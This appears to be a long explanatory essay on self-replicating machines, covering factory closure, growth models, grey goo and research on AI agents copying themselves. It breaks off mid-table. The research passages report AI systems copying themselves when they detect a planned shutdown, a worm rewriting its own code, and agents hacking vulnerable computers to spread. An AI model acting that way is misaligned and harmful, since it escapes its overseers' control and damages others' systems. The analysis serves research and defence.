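Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated why the last few per cent are so expensive. For each chemical element, they asked how many tons of lunar soil the factory would have to process for every ton of new factory:

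R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished factory, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they set at 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so a factory that was 30 per cent aluminium would need a little under 5 tons of soil per ton of factory. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million, so a factory that was 1 per cent copper would need almost 750 tons. The same soil can yield all the elements in turn, so the element with the highest R determines how much soil the factory has to dig.

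Freitas and Zachary tried three mixes of elements. The first used the 84 elements that Freitas had specified for a self-copying interstellar probe, in proportions based on American industry. Full closure, with every element taken from local soil, required 2,984 tons of soil per ton of factory. A mix of 28 elements required 1,631 tons, and the lunar factory's own list of 18 required 45. In all three cases, more than 90 per cent closure required between 2 and 14 tons. They concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth might be cheaper, and that a fully independent factory should be made of elements common in the local soil. The lunar design therefore used aluminium wire insulated with spun rock.

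A factory that has every element it needs could still be unable to make all of its own parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. To cast them all within a year, the casting robot would have to prepare a mould every thirty seconds. Proving closure would mean listing every part and showing that the factory could make enough of each in time. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, and did not attempt it. It argued instead that most machines consist of common parts such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, which four manufacturing processes could probably make. This argument does not cover electronics. For the chip-making plant, the appendix gives a weight of 7 tons, citing a personal communication.

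The team therefore had a calculation for materials, a plausible argument for parts in general, and little more than a placeholder for chips. The missing plan for chips matters because any machine added to make them has parts of its own, which may require yet more machines. The list of parts eventually ends if each part in the original design requires, on average, less than one new part; otherwise it goes on for ever. Human industry shows that the list does end, since the world's machines, with people's help, make all the world's machines. But the world's industry weighs far more than 100 tons, and the NASA team admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

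In 2012 a group of NASA researchers proposed starting with partial closure, using equipment that can make only some of its own parts. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes the plan, in which people land as little as 12 tons of equipment over about twenty years and operate it remotely. The equipment makes more of its own parts as it grows.

### What machines can copy today

The 1980 team also drew up a series of development stages, which are still a good measure of progress. Each stage needs less outside help than the one before, except the second, which adds other products.

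| Stage | What people supply | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | Assemble a copy and load its program, after which the copy must do the same |
| B | A wider range of finished parts | Make other useful products as well |
| C | Metal ingots, bars and sheets | Make all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts |
| D | Soil and ore | Refine all the materials too |

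The best-known physical replicators are at stage A. In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a small tower of robotic cubes that picked up spare cubes and stacked them into a second tower. Each cube already contained its motor and electronics. *More Recent Developments* traces such robots back to Lionel Penrose's self-reproducing blocks of the 1950s, and notes that all these systems need rather specialised surroundings. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues described replicators with living parts, in which clumps of frog cells swept loose cells into piles. The piles developed into new clumps as long as the experimenters supplied more cells. *Robotic Budding* (2026) deals with robots that reproduce from identical cells but take on different shapes.

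3D printing starts with plastic or metal instead of finished modules. Since the 2000s, hobbyists have used RepRap printers to print many of the parts for more RepRap printers, but a person still has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020 that no printer could yet produce a complete robot, including its electronics, motors and power source, without help.

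Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots, supervised by about a hundred people. Even if the robots did all the work on the production line, the plant would produce only robots. To copy itself, it would also need them to build a second factory, including all the machine tools.

As of late 2026, no machine is known to have made a complete working copy of itself from raw materials, or even from bars and sheets of metal. People still provide the chips, the electricity and usually the motors, and they arrange the parts where the machine can reach them.

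### Files and computers

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that self-reproduction can look trivial now that copying a file is so easy. In von Neumann's terms, a program is a description, and the computer supplies the copier and everything else the program needs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) makes this point about self-copying programs such as those in Tierra, which copy the description of an organism but not the means of producing it. The simulated world's laws of physics provide those means.

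Descriptions are cheap to copy, even when they describe something enormous. The NASA team estimated that describing the lunar factory and its site would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That now fits on an inexpensive memory stick, while the factory itself would weigh 100 tons and take a year to build. A network connection of ten gigabits per second could copy a one-terabyte file for a large AI model in less than fourteen minutes, at almost no cost.

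Every running copy still needs computing power, and computers depend on microchips, which the planners of space factories listed among the parts to bring from Earth. A chip plant relies on other companies for its machines and very pure materials. An AI program that could copy itself in minutes might quickly fill the available computers, but after that it could multiply only as fast as people or machines built more computers.

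## How fast copies multiply and what stops them

A population keeps doubling at the same rate only while each new copy has as much material, energy and room as the original did. The formula for geometric growth, N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T), applies only under these conditions because its doubling time, T, is constant. It also has no term for breakdowns, people destroying machines, or the size of the planet.

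### Losses and a ceiling

To include losses, let b be the copying rate, meaning the number of new copies per existing copy per day. If the population doubles every T days, b equals 0.693/T, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Let d be the removal rate, the number of copies lost per existing copy per day, whether they break down or somebody destroys them. Then

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

where e is about 2.718. The population grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller. The starting number has no influence on which of these happens.

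If copies double every three days without removal, the copying rate b is about 0.23 a day. With a removal rate d of 0.10 a day, the population takes a little over five days to double. At 0.20 it takes about 22 days, and at 0.25 the population halves about every 37 days. Removal that falls slightly short of copying therefore still slows growth considerably, and near the threshold a small increase in removal turns growth into decline.

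The formula also needs a ceiling, the carrying capacity K, which is the largest population that the available matter, energy or hardware can support. For a factory that digs its own ore, K depends on ore and power. For a program, it depends on how many computers the program can run on. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the standard equation, now known as the logistic equation, in 1838. Leaving removal aside, it reads

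dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the number of copies added per day. On the right, bN is the number that would be added without crowding, and the bracket is the share of the room that is still free. When the planet is 1% full, the bracket is 0.99 and growth is almost geometric. When it is half full, each copy multiplies at half speed, and when it is full, growth stops. Solving the equation gives

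N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

The table compares a single copy that doubles every three days without any limit to one on a planet with room for a billion.

| Day | Copies without a limit | Copies with a ceiling of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| 75 | 33.6 million | 32.5 million |
| 84 | 268 million | 212 million |
| 90 | 1.07 billion | 518 million |
| 96 | 4.3 billion | 811 million |
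| 105 | 34 billion | 972 million |
| 120 | 1.1 trillion | 999 million |

For the first two months, the populations with and without a ceiling differ by at most about 0.1 per cent, so nobody could tell from a count of the copies whether a ceiling existed or where it was. The population with a ceiling adds copies fastest when the planet is half full, at about day 90, and then levels off.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

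| Starting copies | Doubling time | Ceiling | Time until half full | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 1 billion | 90 days | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 1 billion | 60 days | 1 billion |
| 1 | 1.5 days | 1 billion | 45 days | 1 billion |
| 1 | 3 days | 1 million | 60 days | 1 million |
| 1 | 3 days | 1 trillion | 120 days | 1 trillion |

The final number of copies depends only on the ceiling. Starting with a thousand copies instead of one brings the population to half the ceiling a month sooner, and halving the doubling time brings it there six weeks sooner. The thousand slow copiers lead at first, but after thirty days each group numbers about a million. By day 45 the single fast copier has about half a billion descendants, while the slow group numbers 32 million. The fast copier overtakes because the larger start is equivalent to only ten extra doublings, while the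 advantage of speed grows until the planet fills up.

Real replicators need not follow the logistic equation, a convenient model that assumes crowding slows every copy gradually and equally. A population could instead keep doubling at full speed until its supplies ran out, or stop growing in one crowded place while the rest of the planet was still empty.

### Drexler's bottle

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator in a bottle of chemicals, a detail that is easy to forget because the numbers are so striking. He assumed that each machine would take a thousand seconds to copy itself. This was cautious, because he allowed for a billion atoms per machine, although by his own count the parts came to fewer than 150 million. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 68,719,476,736 (2³⁶) machines.

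If their atoms were mostly carbon, those 69 billion machines would weigh about a milligram and a half. They would weigh a ton after about 29 more doublings, some 18 hours from the start, and outweigh the Earth after another 72 doublings, at about 38 hours. Drexler allowed four more hours for them to outweigh the solar system, but at a thousand seconds per doubling they would need about five. By then the machines would also have to cross space, where nothing travels faster than light.

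None of this would happen, as Drexler said in the same sentence, because the bottle would run dry long before. The doubling time would not stay constant, since later copies would lack the materials that the first one had. If the bottle held a kilogram of chemicals and every atom were usable, the machines would use it all up in fifteen and a half hours. A tank a thousand times as large would last less than three hours longer.

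The magazine COMPUTE! (1987) left out the bottle when it retold Drexler's example, and said the replicators would build their offspring "using air or mud". It also rounded the copying time to about fifteen minutes but kept the figure of 68 billion after ten hours. At exactly fifteen minutes per copy, there would be forty doublings in ten hours and more than a trillion machines, so cutting the copying time by a tenth multiplies the result by sixteen. The switch to air and mud is a much bigger change, because a machine that can live on them could multiply across most of a planet's surface. A later Drexler design, which Freitas and Merkle describe, can copy itself only in a special chemical bath.

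### Moore's artificial plants

Thirty years before Drexler's book, the mathematician Edward F. Moore had thought about replicators that live on air, water and soil. Freitas and Merkle credit him with the first known proposal for a practical use of self-replicating machines. In *Artificial Living Plants*, Moore (1956) described a machine that would sit on the seashore, run on sunlight, extract magnesium and other elements from seawater and sand, and build copies of itself. People would harvest the machines for their materials, much as they harvest cotton.

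Moore thought the doubling time was the best test of a design. Plants that doubled every six months or every year would be very successful, but plants that doubled no faster than money at compound interest would be a poor investment. He calculated that one plant would have 63 descendants after six generations and 1,048,575 after twenty. If the plants doubled every year, the rate the NASA team later chose for its lunar factory, there would be more than a billion after thirty years.

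He also said that the calculation had to allow for plants that "die" through breakdowns, earthquakes or hurricanes. If every plant makes one copy a year and a tenth of all plants then fail, the population grows by a factor of 1.8 a year instead of 2. After thirty years there are about 45 million plants instead of a billion.

Sunlight limits the size and number of the plants. A machine twice as long, wide and tall needs about eight times as much energy to build but catches only four times as much light, so Moore wanted his plants small or very thin. He pointed out that algae on a pond can double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries. Plants that stayed where they were built would shade one another, and the population would "choke itself to death". He therefore gave them wheels or propellers, and suggested that they could migrate like lemmings to where people would harvest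 them.

Moore wrote that the plants would soon fill the oceans and continents if people let them. If each one needed 100 square metres, that would happen about twelve years after their number passed a billion. The market could limit the number of plants grown for profit before they ran out of space. Moore expected that a plant extracting gold from seawater would produce so much that gold would lose most of its value. He thought fresh water would be a better crop.

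### Grey goo and waste heat

Moore's plants would compete with living things for sunlight. In the scenario that Drexler named "grey goo", a name he later regretted, tiny replicators would eat the living things. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was a first attempt to calculate how quickly this "ecophagy", or eating of the environment, could happen.

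Freitas expected self-replicating machines to attack living matter rather than rock, because living matter offers both carbon to build with and fuel to burn, whereas ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. He put the mass of everything alive at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23% is carbon. This limits the total mass of machines made mainly of carbon to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. The smallest machine he thought capable of the job had about 70 million atoms and needed perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. Starting from one such machine, reaching the limit would take about 109 doublings, or three hours. Freitas's figure is closer to two hours, because he assumed that each finished part would start work before the rest of the copy was complete.

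The need for scarce elements could slow this down. In the designs Freitas looked at, a shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. Travel would also take time. Machines drifting on the wind at ten metres per second would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single release point, however fast they multiplied, but only about six hours from ten thousand evenly spaced points. Adding a thousand machines would save very little time unless they were released in different places.

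Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 megajoules of waste heat, roughly five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. Without cooling, a litre of water at room temperature would boil by the time the machines in it weighed about three grams. Drexler's bottle would therefore overheat about eight doublings before its chemicals ran out.

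On a planet, the heat has to escape into space. A warmer Earth radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, but it must also get rid of the heat it receives from the Sun. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling as

t_last = E / (4πR²εσθ⁴ − P_sun)

E is the heat the machines release during that doubling, and R is the radius of the Earth. θ is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates heat. P_sun is the power arriving from the Sun, about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The denominator is the rate at which the Earth can shed extra heat at temperature θ. His simplified Earth has no greenhouse effect and starts at about 8°C.

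| Surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Above 100°C, water boils and the machines begin to destroy the material they feed on. The oceans could in principle absorb all the heat from burning the world's biomass and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. But the machines would be sitting on leaves and soil, surrounded by insulating air, so most of the heat would stay in them and the material they were consuming.

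The heat limit slows growth long before carbon runs short. In Freitas's example, machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds are allowed to warm the surface to no more than 27°C. If travel time is ignored, they complete about 94 doublings in less than three hours. They then weigh 50 million tons, or 0.001% of all living matter, and give off as much heat as the limit allows. After that, they add the same mass every day instead of growing geometrically, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the last seventeen take about seven months.

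Once the machines reach the heat limit, copying faster would no longer speed up their growth. Machines that copied themselves in one second instead of 100 would reach the limit a few hours sooner, but would then multiply at the same overall rate.

The accuracy of these times depends on the figure for waste heat. Freitas noted that near-perfect efficiency, at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, would allow a last doubling in about a thousand seconds without boiling the water, though he knew of no design that efficient. He also seems to have counted 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although he estimated that less than a quarter of that mass could become machines. Counting only the machines would cut his times to a quarter or less. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had "too often been about generalities",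 but also had "a number of concerns" about the paper.

### Fast and hot or slow and hidden

Copying releases heat, so grey goo that spread quickly would be conspicuous. Freitas estimated that machines which warmed the Earth by about 4°C would need about twenty months to consume the living world, or about five if only the finished machines count. He considered 4°C close to the threshold for immediate detection. Climate scientists track changes of a tenth of a degree, so they would notice the warming well before it reached 4°C, though they might take longer to identify machines as the cause. Freitas wanted satellites to watch the Earth continuously in infrared, which would show local hot spots long before the average temperature changed.

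Slower machines would produce less heat, but they would give plants time to grow back. Freitas estimated that regrowth could replace between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter a year, depending on how strongly plants responded. Machines that consumed less than that would make no lasting progress. At 0.4% a year, they would need 250 years to consume today's stock even if nothing grew back, and during that time people could find them by sampling soil and water.

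Replicators that did not depend on living matter could avoid some of these limits. Freitas considered airborne dust that takes carbon from the air and power from sunlight. The dust stops growing exponentially when the machines' combined shadow covers the Earth. Additional machines then only take light from the others, so the dust's total mass grows at a steady rate. He called this the "opacity brake". It would begin when the dust had used 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere, and using the rest would take another 72 days.

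### What it takes to remove them

Removal eliminates the machines only if people destroy copies faster than the copies multiply. At a slower steady rate, the population settles at K × (1 − d/b), where K is the number of machines the planet can hold, d is the removal rate and b is the copying rate. On a planet with room for a billion, a removal rate equal to 90% of the copying rate leaves 100 million machines in place for as long as the effort continues.

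A single purge achieves even less, because the survivors keep copying themselves. If the population doubles every three days, it can lose 99.9% of its copies and return to its old size in a month.

Freitas expressed the condition in terms of defensive machines. To hold a population of replicators steady, the total mass of the defenders must be at least

(t_destroy / t_copy) × the mass of the replicators

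where t_destroy is the time one defender needs to find and disable one replicator, and t_copy is the time a replicator needs to copy itself. If copying takes 100 seconds and destruction takes one, a kilogram of defenders can hold 100 kilograms of replicators. Freitas expected destruction to be much quicker than copying, since breaking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. But t_destroy includes the search. If it takes 10,000 seconds to find each replicator, the defenders must outweigh the replicators by 100 to one. Searching is likely to be slowest at the beginning, when there are few replicators to find. To check every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, Freitas estimated, would take 10²¹ microscopic monitors, although they would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres.

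Each time the replicators double, so does the number of defenders needed to stop them. If they double every three days, a team that waits a month needs to be about a thousand times as large. If the team's size is fixed, delay can make the task impossible. At this growth rate, a team that can destroy 10,000 copies a day finishes in under three days if it starts when there are 20,000, but needs about eleven days if it waits until there are 40,000. Above about 43,000, the copies multiply faster than the team can destroy them.

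Freitas's airborne dust doubles about every half hour, so it would cover the Earth about three and a half hours after it dimmed the Sun by a detectable 1%. A detector a million times as sensitive would give only about fourteen hours' warning. As a defence, he proposed that other tiny machines, launched from a million sites, drag a fine mesh through the whole atmosphere in 24 hours. That is far too slow to stop dust that is still doubling, and Freitas relied on the opacity brake to end the doubling first. He also suggested that ten thousand times as much mesh could filter the air in about fifteen minutes, faster than the dust doubles. That mesh would weigh about 44 million tons by his figures, and defenders would have to make it before the dust appeared.

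## AI programs that have copied themselves in tests

Since 2025, several research groups have watched AI agents set up working copies of AI systems on other computers, and in some tests the copies made further copies. These results bear on the scenario's first two premises, that whole copies of a machine mind are possible and that each copy can make more. In each test, though, the researchers supplied something that a replicator outside a test would have to find or work out for itself, such as computers with known weaknesses or ready-made tools for installing the copy.

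Self-copying software is much older than language models. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that spread between computers without human help, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues. WannaCry had a fixed method of attack, so owners could stop it by repairing the flaw it relied on. An AI agent, however, can examine each computer it finds and try another attack if the first fails.

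### Copying the program and copying the weights

An AI agent consists of a language model, which chooses actions, and a much smaller program, which carries them out and sends the results back to the model. The agent can copy just the program, with the copy using the same model over the internet, or it can copy the model's weights too, so that the copy has its own model.

The text files that define an agent such as OpenClaw take up about 50 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. But copies of such an agent all stop if the company running the language model cuts off access. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested mainly models with publicly available weights.

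A copy with its own weights has no such off switch, but the files are much larger. Each parameter, one of the numbers that make up the weights, usually takes up two bytes, or about half a byte after heavy compression, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The largest models that Pan and colleagues tested had 123 billion parameters. Nolan reports that some of the leading companies' models may have more than 5 trillion.

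At the other extreme, Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 768-megabyte model with one billion parameters on a cheap computer in his house. He gave it a list of three devices it could control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

The table shows what each kind of copy needs. The processors are data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the figures cover only what is needed to store the weights.

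| What the agent copies | Approximate size | What the copy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text files alone | 50 kilobytes | Almost any computer, plus access to somebody else's model |
| 1 billion parameters, compressed | 0.8 gigabytes | A small household computer |
| 26 billion parameters, compressed | 13 gigabytes | A good home computer |
| 123 billion parameters | 246 gigabytes | At least 4 processors |
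| 5 trillion parameters | 10,000 gigabytes | At least 125 processors |

Larger models are generally better at replicating themselves and less likely to make a mistake in the process, but few computers can run them, while far more could run smaller models.

### Copying with permission

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a test of 32 AI systems. They defined self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with the same functions on a computer the system can access. Each system combined a different language model with the same agent program and had ten attempts. Without step-by-step instructions, it had to log in to the target computer, transfer its program and weights, install any missing software and start everything. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters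 to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

An attempt counted as a success if both the model and the program were running on the target and responding to queries. Such successes are good evidence that whole copies are possible, but less direct evidence for the premise about further copying. A copy with the same weights and program should be able to do whatever the original did, but it did not have to copy itself for the attempt to count.

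In one of the Fudan team's more difficult tests, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down. The team recorded cases in which the system then copied itself, although nobody had told it to.

The UK's AI Security Institute published a broader set of tests, RepliBench, in 2025. Black and colleagues gave seven leading models tasks covering different parts of replication. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by renting computers online, but struggled to install themselves on the computers and keep access for long. In one task, Recursive Replication, an agent had to deploy copies of itself across a network, and the copies then had to do the same. None of the seven could yet perform every part of replication. Black and colleagues added that a model that passed every task separately might still fail to combine them.

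Pan and colleagues presented their result as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found that their own models could complete only a few of the tasks involved. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Fudan systems had, in Zuse's terms, a more generous frame. They could read their own weights and already had access to a computer to copy them to. An agent that runs on a company's private model would first have to get the weights out of the company's systems and then find somewhere to run them.

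### Copies that broke into other computers

In May 2026 the research organisation Palisade Research removed one form of help that earlier tests had provided. Its agents had to break into the target computer before they could install anything there. If an agent succeeded, its copy received the same task for the next computer. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the targets were deliberately vulnerable.

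Palisade reported an 81 per cent success rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Alibaba's Qwen3.6, a model with public weights and 27 billion parameters, also reached 33 per cent. An older Qwen model more than four times as large scored between 6 and 19 per cent, depending on the weakness in the target.

Claude's score, the highest, measures how often it installed another model, not how often it copied itself. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen weights instead, while the Qwen agents copied their own. An agent installed by Claude would be only as capable as Qwen, so later generations would be less likely to succeed. If the installed model were the 27-billion-parameter Qwen and each agent had one attempt, a chain of three successes would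 have about a 9 per cent chance (0.81 × 0.33 × 0.33). If every copy were as capable as Claude, the chance would be 53 per cent.

Even so, scores had risen quickly. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4, had scored only about 5 per cent in May 2025. One of the experts who spoke to Live Science thought this rise was the new part of the result.

Live in the Future, a website, describes one chain of copies that passed through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes, at roughly 50 minutes a step. Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates from such results. With unlimited targets, it projects about 13,000 copies after 12 hours, equivalent to doubling every 53 minutes. The projection depends on every copy continuing to find another vulnerable computer, whereas the replicators in Drexler's bottle eventually run out of chemicals.

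### An AI worm in a simulated company

Guan and colleagues let copies spread for much longer. In 2026 they released an AI worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated company servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm used a publicly available language model that fits on one data-centre processor. It ran for seven days without human help, and the team repeated the experiment 15 times.

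On average, copies ran on 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 61.8 per cent. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations, so copies of copies could still copy themselves. The worm made 954 attempts in all, of which 306 ended with a new copy running. Failed attempts mostly caused delay, because another copy could return to the same machine with a new plan.

The number of copies rose roughly linearly at first, not geometrically, and then more slowly as fewer machines remained and those left were harder to infect. The network's small size may partly explain this, since a doubling population would fill its 33 machines after about five doublings. But the result is also a reason not to assume that copies able to reproduce will double at a steady rate.

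Most of the copies contained only the agent program. Of the 33 machines, 28 had no processor suitable for the language model, so the worm was designed so that copies on those machines would send their queries to a model running elsewhere. In the main experiments, every copy used a model running on a pool of processors that the researchers provided. In separate experiments, the researchers tested whether the worm could set up the model on processors it had captured, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

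The researchers had also given the worm tools for the installation, because its language model kept making errors when it tried to do this unaided. With the tools, it launched a copy in 88 per cent of the cases where it had gained full control of a machine. The tools are part of the worm, so it does not rely on outside help for them after release, but human programmers had solved part of the replication problem in advance.

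The copies were not always exact. After failed attempts, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code without being instructed to. Guan and colleagues therefore checked each machine directly rather than trusting the worm's records. They had also put the controls that confined the worm outside the simulated machines, where it could not change them.

### Small models on household devices

In October 2026 two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman, asked whether a replicator could operate without data centres. They tested the main parts of the process separately and did not release a complete replicator.

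The researchers first bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, with 4 gigabytes of memory each, for about $55 apiece. No single box could hold Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, so they divided it among all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often less than a word, so this comes to about a thousand words an hour.

The researchers had divided up the model themselves, so they also tested whether a small model could install another on unfamiliar equipment. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. Later copies could read notes that earlier ones had left about what had gone wrong. Nolan reports that this raised the success rate from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, advice from the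 much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no difference, because the small model could not work out what to ask. The notes did not change the weights, so a population of copies could get better at copying without further training.

The most complete test used eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. Starting from one, an AI worm had to find the others, copy itself across and set up a working language model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

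The devices in this test required no password or other proof of identity, and Saxton notes that the researchers therefore treat the result as an upper bound. In a less obvious simplification, GLM-5.2, a large model, installed the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on each device instead of a copy of itself. According to the researchers' findings, a model as small as Llama could not yet have reliably continued the process alone.

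Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and replicators that carry their own weights may be possible shortly afterwards. This forecast applies to the simplified test, and a small model that passed it would still have to break into devices that people had tried to protect.

### How far a doubling every few days would go

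Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, but nobody has measured how fast such a program spreads between real homes. How far it could spread depends on the number of vulnerable devices. 华尔街见闻 reports that they compare it with Kimwolf, a network of hijacked TV boxes, routers and similar equipment that included more than two million devices at its peak. If an AI replicator took over two million devices and needed 15 for each copy, it could run about 133,000 copies.

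Reaching that ceiling from a single copy takes about 17 doublings. The logistic equation, which slows the growth as free devices run out, gives these times:

| Doubling time | Half the ceiling | 90 per cent of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 34 days | 40 days |
| 3 days | 51 days | 61 days |
| 7 days | 119 days | 141 days |

At three days per doubling, the replicator would have about a thousand copies after a month, occupying less than 1 per cent of the available devices, and would fill most of the rest during the following month. At its maximum, there would be one copy for every 60,000 people on Earth, each writing about a thousand words an hour. That would be a serious security problem, but people would still far outnumber the copies.

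The calculation leaves out losses, which could be considerable if each copy relied on 15 boxes. In the Anthropic experiment, each box handled a different part of the model, so switching off any one would stop the copy until another box replaced it. If 1 per cent of boxes dropped out each day and the copies had no spares, about 14 per cent of copies would fail each day, and a population that would otherwise double every three days would take nearly nine. At 2 per cent a day, the population would shrink. A replicator could reduce these losses by keeping spare boxes, and a capable model that fitted on one device would not have this problem.

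### Objections from security experts

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected the suggestion that AI models can already spread this way. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's main objections to Anthropic's experiments were that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the devices let anyone in. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed" to demonstrate what the headline said.

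Zhou and Freeman had conceded much of this. Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and they claim in their headline only that models "may be capable" of replicating. Kurtzer's objection about open devices most weakens any estimate of how fast a replicator would spread, because a real one would waste time on devices it could not enter. The explicit instructions matter less to whether AI systems can replicate, but they would greatly weaken any claim that these tests show AI systems want to multiply. The Decoder likewise notes that Palisade's study tested whether agents could replicate, not whether they were inclined to.

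Criminals could also give such instructions, and the experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals than about AI systems acting on their own. A criminal's worm would still satisfy the first two premises if its copies could keep reproducing. It might be easier to stop if its owner kept a way to control it.

The Toronto team's experiment was also unrealistic in some respects. Every machine in its network had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore does not show whether the worm could find scattered targets in a well-protected network or survive once defenders noticed it. They argue that such weaknesses are common in real companies, and that most failed break-ins came from coding errors that better models should make less often. They also deliberately left out features that would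 have helped the worm hide.

To counter self-copying AI models, Anthropic proposes to make devices harder to enter, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Defenders would not have to protect every device if they removed copies faster than new ones appeared.

The size of the weights may help defenders, because a TV box that suddenly sent several gigabytes of data to other devices would be conspicuous to an internet provider. The copies could instead download the weights from a public website, but the website's operators could look for the downloads and block them. An agent that copied only its text files would avoid both problems, but would still depend on somebody else's language model.

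## How a multiplying mind would displace a population

If a thousand digital minds doubled in number every six months, they would outnumber the world's 8.2 billion people after about 23 doublings, or eleven and a half years. In general, the time one population takes to overtake another is

t = ln(H₀/M₀) / (m − h)

Here H₀ and M₀ are the numbers of humans and machines at the start, ln is the natural logarithm, and h and m are the yearly growth rates. A doubling every six months makes m about 1.39. The human population is still growing by a little under 1 per cent a year, which delays the crossing by about a month. Machines would eventually outnumber humans at any growth rate that stayed higher than the human one. If human numbers stayed constant, machines that doubled only once a decade would be the majority in 230 years.

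If digital minds doubled every six months, they would make up about 11 percent of all minds after ten years and more than 99 percent after fifteen.

The calculation assumes that hardware grows as fast as the number of minds. If each digital mind needed a kilowatt, roughly what one data-centre AI chip draws, 8.2 billion of them would use more than twice the electricity the world now generates. At 20 watts each, about what a human brain uses, they would need 5 per cent of what the world generates.

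A minority can live well, however. *Life after work*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, gives the example of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce. Citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month, and the law reserves most welfare benefits for them. But migrant workers cannot double their numbers every six months, and the Qatari state decides how many to let in.

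### When one population excludes another

The logistic equation describes one population filling the room available to it. Ecologists extend it to two populations by letting each use up some of the other's room. With H for people and M for machines, the equations in LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation*, a page from a biology textbook, become

dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + αM)/K_H)

dM/dt = r_M × M × (1 − (M + βH)/K_M)

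K_H is the number of people the world could support without machines, and K_M is the number of machines it could support without people. r_H and r_M are the growth rates of people and machines without crowding. α measures how much of people's room one machine uses up, compared with one more person. If α is 2, each machine uses up as much as two more people would. If α is zero, machines use nothing that people need. β measures the effect of one person on the machines in the same way.

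Both populations persist if each could grow from small numbers while the other was at its maximum. For people, this requires K_H to be larger than αK_M. For machines, it requires K_M to be larger than βK_H. There are four possible outcomes:

| Could a few people multiply on a planet full of machines? | Could a few machines multiply on a planet full of people? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
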